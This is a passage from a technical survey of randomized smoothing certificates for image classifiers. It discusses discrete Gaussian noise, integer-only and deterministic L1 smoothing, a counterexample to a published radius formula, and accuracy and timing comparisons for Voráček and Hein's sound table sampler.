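The discretized normal is slightly wider, because rounding adds about 1/12 to the variance. The difference shrinks quickly as σ grows. For 8-bit images at σ = 0.5 (127.5 steps), the total variation distance between the two is about 10⁻⁶ per pixel value.

A program can sample the discrete Gaussian exactly, using only random bits and arithmetic on whole numbers and fractions. The method has three stages.

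1. Build a coin that succeeds with probability e^(−γ), for a fraction γ between 0 and 1. Toss coins with success probabilities γ, γ/2, γ/3 and so on until one fails. The first failure falls on an odd-numbered toss with probability 1 − γ + γ²/2 − γ³/6 + …, which is e^(−γ). For a larger γ, split it into parts of at most 1 and require every part's coin to succeed.
2. Use such coins to draw a whole number y with probability proportional to e^(−|y|/t), where t is a whole number close to σ. Counting how many e^(−1/t) coins succeed in a row gives the size of y, and a fair coin gives its sign. (A "negative zero" means starting again, or zero would come up twice as often as it should.)
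3. Keep y with probability exp(−(|y| − σ²/t)²/(2σ²)), and otherwise return to stage 2. When we multiply this by the probability from stage 2, the terms in |y|/t cancel and leave exp(−y²/(2σ²)) times a constant.

Nothing in these stages rounds a number, so the sampler has no error to bound, provided σ² is a fraction.

### Why the discrete Gaussian needs its own proof

The original theorem covers the discretized normal because we can treat the rounding step as part of the base classifier. It would also cover the discrete Gaussian if a single function G could turn Gaussian noise around every x into discrete Gaussian noise around the same x, with the same σ.

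No such function exists. When the centre shifts by one step, each point has a ratio r of its new probability (or density) to its old one. The average of r² under the old distribution is e^(1/σ²) for both the ordinary and the discrete Gaussian. But because there are only countably many whole numbers, G would have to send points with different ratios to the same whole number. The ratio there would be an average of those points' ratios, and averaging different numbers lowers their mean square. The average of r² would therefore be smaller for the discrete Gaussian than for the ordinary one, which contradicts their being equal.

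A proof for the discrete Gaussian has to go back to the Neyman–Pearson argument. For shifts by whole steps, the normalizing constant Z is the same at both centres and cancels, so the likelihood ratio at each point is the same exponential as for continuous Gaussian noise, and the worst base classifiers still return A on half-spaces. But for continuous Gaussian noise, the probability of a half-space depends only on the distance to its boundary, because any weighted sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* notes that the discrete version lacks this property, so the probability can also depend on the direction of the shift.

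### Smoothing on integer-only hardware

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, add discrete Gaussian noise to images and classify them with networks that compute in 8-bit integers. Integer addition is exact, so the last digits of a noisy pixel don't reveal its original value, and the order of addition inside the network doesn't affect the result.

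They considered storing rounded Gaussian noise in advance but rejected it because they thought the rounding error would be hard to account for in a proof. The argument above shows that it isn't hard. The table sampler of Voráček and Hein needs only integer comparisons and additions once its breakpoints are computed, so it could run on the same chips, and the original theorem would still apply.

The procedure follows that of Cohen and colleagues except for the noise and the radius, which the proof gives as

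R = (σ/2)(Q(p) − Q(q)).

Here q is an upper bound on the probability of any other class, and Q, the inverse of the discrete Gaussian's cumulative distribution, gives the smallest whole number at which the cumulative probability reaches a given value. The device looks up Q in a stored table and returns R² to avoid computing a square root. With σ = 0.25, Lin and colleagues certified a correct answer at radius 0.5 for 42% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 44% for a floating-point network. A certificate took 55.8 seconds on a desktop processor instead of 194.4.

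They argue for discrete noise partly by comparing it with a pipeline that adds ordinary Gaussian noise and then quantizes the image. At σ = 1, that pipeline certified only 19% of images at radius 0.25, against 35% with discrete noise. The gap must come from the training or from the way the pipeline quantized its images, not from the choice of distribution. If both pipelines used steps of 1/255, switching from one noise to the other would change any given network's vote shares by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

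### A false radius from the printed formula

Voráček and Hein raise two objections to this certificate. Q is a step function, so with σ = 1 and two classes the formula can only give whole-number radii. But changing two pixel values by one step each moves the image a distance of √2, and a sharp certificate should be able to give such radii.

They also object that the proof treats a half-space with its boundary at Q(p) as having probability exactly p. With σ = 1, the cumulative probability is 0.699 at 0 and 0.941 at 1, so Q(0.75) and Q(0.9) are both 1. For a shift along one coordinate, both values of p therefore give the same half-space, whose probability is 0.941, not p. The proof also gives this half-space probability p around the shifted image, although moving the centre towards the boundary must lower the probability. Voráček and Hein conclude that they cannot rely on the method, but they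 don't present a false certificate.

One is easy to construct. Take an image x with three pixel values and σ = 1, and let s be the sum of the three differences between a noisy copy and x. Let F return A if s is at most 2, or if s is 3 and the first two differences are equal. Otherwise F returns B. Around x, the probability of A is

0.9284 + 0.0156 = 0.9440.

This is above 0.941, so Q(p) = 2 and, by symmetry, Q(1 − p) = −2. The formula gives R = 2.

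Now raise each of the three values by one step, a shift of length √3 ≈ 1.73. For F to return A, the noise must now sum to −1 or less, or to 0 with its first two values equal. This has probability

0.3848 + 0.0698 = 0.4546,

so the smoothed classifier returns B and the certificate is false. No sampling error or rounding is involved. The ordinary formula σΦ⁻¹(p) gives 1.59 for the same p, which stops short of the shifted image.

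### What survives at the noise levels used for images

The example depends on noise of about one intensity step, which is less than anyone uses to smooth photographs. Lin and colleagues also may not have used the formula from their proof in their experiments. Their pseudocode uses the ordinary Φ⁻¹, which Voráček and Hein take to mean Q. If radii came only in multiples of σ, the certified accuracy at σ = 1 would be the same at every radius from 0.25 to 1, but it falls from 35% to 28%, 23% and 18%. So the experiments used either the ordinary Φ⁻¹ or a discrete inverse on a much finer grid. On a grid of 1/255, restricting radii to whole steps would lower them by at most 0.004.

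The ordinary formula is nearly right at these noise levels, and the total variation correction from the section on noise sources can be used to show this. With all quantities measured in steps, a discrete Gaussian with noise level σ is almost the same as a rounded Gaussian with variance σ² − 1/12, because rounding adds the missing 1/12. For large σ, the total variation distance between them is below 0.001/σ⁴ per pixel value. At σ = 0.25, or 63.75 steps, that is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per pixel value and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a whole CIFAR-10 image. Subtracting the whole-image distance from p and using the slightly smaller standard deviation in the formula lowers the radius for 100,000 unanimous votes by less than 0.001σ. With these two changes, the original theorem gives a valid certificate for discrete Gaussian noise, for every altered image whose pixel values are whole steps.

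### Replacing random noise with an exhaustive count

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, measure an alteration by its L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. To hide most of each pixel's value, their method splits the range of intensities at a threshold and replaces the value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. If the threshold lies above the whole range, the value becomes the midpoint of the whole range, which carries no information about the original pixel.

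Thresholds lie halfway between intensity steps, so a pixel never falls exactly on one. Here is a small case with intensities from 0 to 4 and five possible thresholds:

| Threshold | A pixel of 1 becomes | A pixel of 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 2 |

The two columns differ only at 1.5, the one threshold between the two pixel values. The certificate rests on this fact.

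For a full image with M possible thresholds, the program works as follows.

1. Before anyone uses the classifier, choose an arbitrary offset for each pixel position and store the offsets with it.
2. Go through the M possible values of a single base threshold. For each one, add the offsets to get a threshold for every pixel, wrapping round to the start after the highest.
3. Replace every pixel by its midpoint, run F on the result, and record the class.
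4. After all M runs, return the class with the most votes.

Over the M runs, each pixel is compared with every threshold exactly once, so changing one pixel by one step changes the input to F in exactly one run. A change totaling k steps over all pixels affects at most k runs, so the leading class loses at most k votes and any rival gains at most k. The answer stays the same if 2k is less than the lead.

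Suppose M = 510 and the vote is 450 to 40. The lead is 410, so no alteration totalling fewer than 205 steps can change the answer. This is an L1 distance of 0.80 on the scale from 0 to 1. Because the program has run every case, the vote shares are exact, so the certificate needs no Clopper–Pearson bound and has no failure probability.

The thresholds of different pixels are strongly correlated because they are all computed from one base value. The proof allows this because it counts the affected runs for each pixel and adds the counts, which is valid however the thresholds are related. If the thresholds had to be independent, an exact count would require Mᵈ runs for d pixel values. The offsets improve accuracy. Without them, every pixel would have the same threshold, and the whole image would turn a uniform grey in every run with a threshold above the range.

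Ordinary additive noise doesn't allow this shortcut. Levine and Feizi give the example of adding the same uniform random number to both values of a two-pixel image, where F returns 1 if the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The noise cancels in the difference, so F always returns 1 for the image (0.8, 0.2) and never for (0.6, 0.4). The vote share therefore changes by 1 between these images, although the usual certificate for independent uniform noise limits the change to 0.4.

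On CIFAR-10, the method certified a correct answer at L1 distance 4 for 36% of the images, compared with 27% for the best earlier method, which sampled uniform noise. At the highest setting, it made about 3,090 runs per image instead of 100,000, and took 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44.

### Which premises disappear, and which distance remains

Most of the numerical premises are not needed here. Comparing a pixel with a threshold is exact when both are whole numbers of half-steps. Computing a midpoint may involve rounding, but the midpoint depends only on the threshold and on which side of it the pixel lies, so F receives identical values for two images whose pixels lie on the same sides of the same thresholds. The offsets come from a pseudo-random generator, but the certificate holds for any offsets, even ones an adversary picked. The final step is also exact because it compares two whole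 numbers.

F still has to be a fixed function. The exhaustive count runs each case only once, so even independent randomness in F, which sampling allows, would make the count random. Differences in batch size or hardware between certification and use still matter. The certificate also covers only altered images on the same grid of intensities, which for 8-bit files is every image an attacker could save.

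The method's L1 certificate implies only a small Euclidean radius, whereas Gaussian smoothing certifies Euclidean distance directly. Each value changes by a whole number of steps n, and |n| ≤ n², so a perturbation whose squared Euclidean length is below 1,020, measured in steps, also has an L1 length below 1,020 steps. An L1 radius of 4, which is 1,020 steps, therefore guarantees a Euclidean radius of √1020 ≈ 32 steps, or 0.125. Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.25 can certify a Euclidean radius of up to 0.95.

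Levine and Feizi leave open whether their approach extends to other distances. They cite a deterministic Euclidean method by Kao and colleagues, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. To be practical, it has to smooth a low-dimensional representation inside the network, and another technique must limit how much the earlier layers can magnify a change to the input. This requires a proof about the network's weights, which smoothing was meant to avoid.

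## What sound smoothing costs in radius and time

Voráček and Hein's table sampler keeps the full Euclidean radius formula of Gaussian smoothing for 8-bit images, and on a test set it takes almost the same time as the standard procedure. It could still affect the radius if the theory requires a deduction from p, as some other repairs do, or because the network might vote differently on the rounded images it now receives.

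### No deduction from the radius

Correcting for sampler error or for disagreement between implementations reduces p, which shrinks every radius. The table sampler needs no such correction when the pixel values are whole intensity steps. Voráček and Hein prove that the theorem applies directly to F∘g_k, the base classifier with the rounding step in front, so the radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p). Only inputs off the grid lose radius by construction, up to 0.055 in the earlier example with a spacing of 1/1000.

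The value of p can still change, because the votes now come from F∘g_k instead of F, and the theory puts no limit on this change. Suppose F returns A unless every pixel of the noisy image is an exact multiple of 1/255. With ideal Gaussian noise, F returns A practically every time. After rounding, every pixel is a multiple of 1/255, so F never returns A.

A trained network is unlikely to behave like that, because the rounding is small compared with the noise. Rounding to the nearest step changes a pixel value by about 0.0011 (root mean square), which is 0.9% of the noise level at σ = 0.12 and 0.1% at σ = 1. The clipping in g_k matters even less, because with the margin that Voráček and Hein used for CIFAR-10, fewer than one noisy copy in 100,000 contains a clipped value, even at σ = 1. Experiments are needed to show whether the votes of real networks change noticeably.

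### Certified accuracy with both procedures

Voráček and Hein ran both procedures on networks they chose arbitrarily from a collection that Salman and colleagues had published in 2019: three families of ResNet-110 networks for CIFAR-10 and two families of ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Each family had a separate network for every noise level. They used 500 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images, with 100,000 noisy copies per image for the first CIFAR-10 family and 10,000 for the others.

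The results are certified accuracies, the share of images for which the procedure certifies the correct class with at least a given radius. The selection below includes the largest differences in either direction for both datasets.

| Networks | σ | Radius | Sound | Standard | Difference in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first family | 0.12 | 0.25 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, first family | 0.25 | 0.5 | 60.0% | 60.2% | −1 |
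| CIFAR-10, first family | 0.5 | 1.5 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, first family | 1 | 0 | 51.2% | 51.6% | −2 |
| CIFAR-10, second family | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20.4% | 19.4% | +5 |
| CIFAR-10, third family | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25.8% | 26.4% | −3 |
| ImageNet, first family | 0.25 | 0.5 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 0 |
| ImageNet, first family | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33.0% | 32.3% | +7 |
| ImageNet, second family | 0.5 | 1.25 | 33.1% | 33.7% | −6 |
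| ImageNet, second family | 1 | 1 | 32.7% | 32.4% | +3 |

The full results contain 119 pairs of certified accuracies above zero. The sound procedure has the higher accuracy in 35 pairs and the lower in 36, and the two are equal in the other 48. On average, its accuracy is 0.007 percentage points higher, a difference too small to be meaningful.

### Why the largest differences are probably chance

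Three of the largest differences occur at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.5, in runs with 10,000 copies. That radius is 3σ, close to the maximum certifiable radius of 3.20σ for this sample size. An input can be certified at that radius only if at most 3 of the 10,000 votes go to other classes.

If the network errs on 3 in 10,000 noisy copies of an image, a run loses 3 votes or fewer with probability 65%, so two runs of the same procedure with different noise would disagree about the image 46% of the time. The two procedures in the experiment also used different noise, so such an image can change status between them even if rounding has no effect.

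With 100,000 copies, the same radius allows about 100 lost votes. That count varies by only about 10% from run to run, so fewer images are close enough to the limit to change status by chance. In the CIFAR-10 family with 100,000 copies, the two procedures differ by at most two images at any radius. If rounding caused the larger differences, they should not shrink as the sample grows.

A second run of the standard procedure with new noise would have measured this chance variation directly, but Voráček and Hein do not report one.

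### How small a loss the comparison could detect

One image accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the CIFAR-10 results and 0.1 points of the ImageNet results. Suppose 20 of the 500 CIFAR-10 images are so close to the limit that each run certifies each one with probability one half. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about three images, or 0.6 points. Comparing two runs could therefore reveal a real loss of 2 points at one radius, but not a loss of 0.2 points.

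Combining the results makes the comparison more sensitive, but less so than 119 independent pairs would. All the radii for one network come from the same vote counts, so the 119 pairs represent only 18 pairs of runs. These still show no tendency towards lower accuracy with the sound procedure, and the average difference in accuracy is so close to zero that a typical loss of even half a percentage point is unlikely.

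The published tables also give only totals, which would stay the same if rounding removed the certificates of three images and gave certificates to three others. Even if no image in a sample of 500 had changed status, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.6% of all such images change, so rounding could still affect rare images.

Running the network on each noisy copy with and without rounding would be a more sensitive test, because both versions would share the same noise. Publishing the vote counts for each image would also help, since two images with the same certified status can have different radii.

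The evidence covers two ResNet designs and noise levels σ from 0.12 to 1. Rounding errors grow relative to the noise as σ falls, so the comparison would need to be repeated for much weaker noise, and also for a coarser grid.

### Running time

Voráček and Hein timed the certification of one image on a Tesla V100 GPU. The table lists the sound procedure three times, once for each way of supplying its noise.

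| Noise | CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | ImageNet, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 9.82 s | 8.65 s |
| Sound, each batch applied to all images before the next is drawn | 9.87 s | 8.67 s |
| Sound, stored in files and reloaded for every image | 10.47 s | 12.36 s |
| Sound, drawn afresh for every image | 31.70 s | 129 s |

When each batch is applied to the whole test set, the sound procedure takes 0.5% longer than the standard one on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% longer on ImageNet. Neither increase exceeds the standard deviation of the standard procedure's time per image. The standard procedure would take 27.3 hours on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, and the sound one would take about eight minutes more.

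Drawing fresh noise makes certification 3.2 times slower on CIFAR-10 and 15 times slower on ImageNet. The ratios differ mainly because ImageNet images are larger. The extra time per pixel value is similar, at about 71 nanoseconds on CIFAR-10 and 80 on ImageNet. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, but ResNet-50 takes only about nine times as long to classify it as ResNet-110 takes to classify a CIFAR-10 image.

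Voráček and Hein regard the slower sampling as an implementation issue, and their pseudocode could indeed be faster. It compares each random integer with the breakpoints one by one, which can take hundreds of comparisons. A binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, would need about ten or eleven for the tables they timed. They ran a vectorized version of the pseudocode, so it is uncertain how much time a binary search would save.

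The timing runs used smaller tables than the accuracy runs. For CIFAR-10, the margin k was 1 on the scale from 0 to 1, rather than the 6 used in the accuracy runs, and for ImageNet it was 3 rather than 12. A larger margin hardly affects the time with shared noise, but it could make fresh noise even slower if the program checks the breakpoints in order.

On one processor core, computing the 1,020 breakpoints for CIFAR-10 took 4 minutes, and computing the 2,040 for ImageNet took 6 minutes. At these rates, the 3,570 breakpoints of the CIFAR-10 accuracy experiments would take 10 to 14 minutes. The table has to be computed only once for each noise level and takes up less than 30 kilobytes, so one group could publish it for everyone else.

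Sound smoothing also requires only a small change to existing software. For the version that reads noise from files, Voráček and Hein changed two lines of Salman and colleagues' code and added one class.

### When fresh noise is worth the time

Fresh noise makes failures on different images independent, which helps a researcher who counts broken certificates.

It also protects against someone who chooses the image after seeing the noise. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the image and F were fixed before the program drew the noise. An attacker who knew the stored noise vectors could try many images on them and submit one that happened to receive too many votes for A. If the bound fails with probability 0.001 for each of 1,000 images, the attacker can expect to find one such image. A service that certifies its customers' images has this problem, but public test sets do not, as long as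 the program draws the noise without regard to the images.

Such a service could avoid most of the extra time by collecting images first and then drawing one set of noise for the whole batch. If it must answer immediately, it can draw fresh noise or keep a stored set secret. A secret set gives weaker protection than fresh noise, because each certificate reveals something about the stored noise and an attacker could submit many images to learn more. At two bytes per value, the stored set occupies about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and 3 gigabytes for 10,000 ImageNet copies, which helps explain why reloading it adds 3.7 seconds to each ImageNet certificate.

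Ordinary predictions need far fewer copies than certificates. At the measured rates, generating fresh table noise for a vote of 100 copies would take about 0.02 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 seconds on ImageNet. Running the network on those copies takes about 0.01 and 0.09 seconds, so on large images a faster sampler would matter more for a deployed classifier than for certifying a test set.

### Sound sampling in recent papers and code

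The sound procedure has been public since 2022, but recent work does not always use it. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, from September 2026, cites Voráček and Hein but still adds ordinary PyTorch noise in its experiments. The paper also examines the code released with AuditVotes, a 2026 smoothing method by Lai and colleagues. That code adds unseeded PyTorch noise to the pixel values, computes a binomial lower bound, and multiplies σ by SciPy's `norm.ppf`, much as the code of Cohen and colleagues does. One paper and one code release are not enough to show how common this is.

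The 2026 paper kept the ordinary noise to reproduce the behaviour of the released system it was testing. It does not claim floating-point soundness for its main experiments. A separate experiment on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set of the same kind, uses outward rounding to validate the step from vote counts to radii. The paper states that this validation does not cover generating the noise or running the network.

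The paper's main finding is a wrong formula for classifiers that discard noisy copies, which causes a much larger error than rounding does. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the AuditVotes code calculates a certified accuracy of 60.1%, while a valid calculation for the same classifier gives 32.0%. By comparison, replacing the sampler in Voráček and Hein's experiments never changed the certified accuracy by more than one percentage point.

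Recomputing the radii from the paper's stored vote counts would fix only the final calculation, because the counts come from noise added in floating point. Making the sampling sound as well would require running the network again on rounded noisy images. The original CIFAR-10 run, with 10,100 copies of each of the 10,000 test images, took 2.1 hours on one consumer graphics card. With shared table noise, a new run should take about the same time, plus a few minutes to compute the breakpoints.
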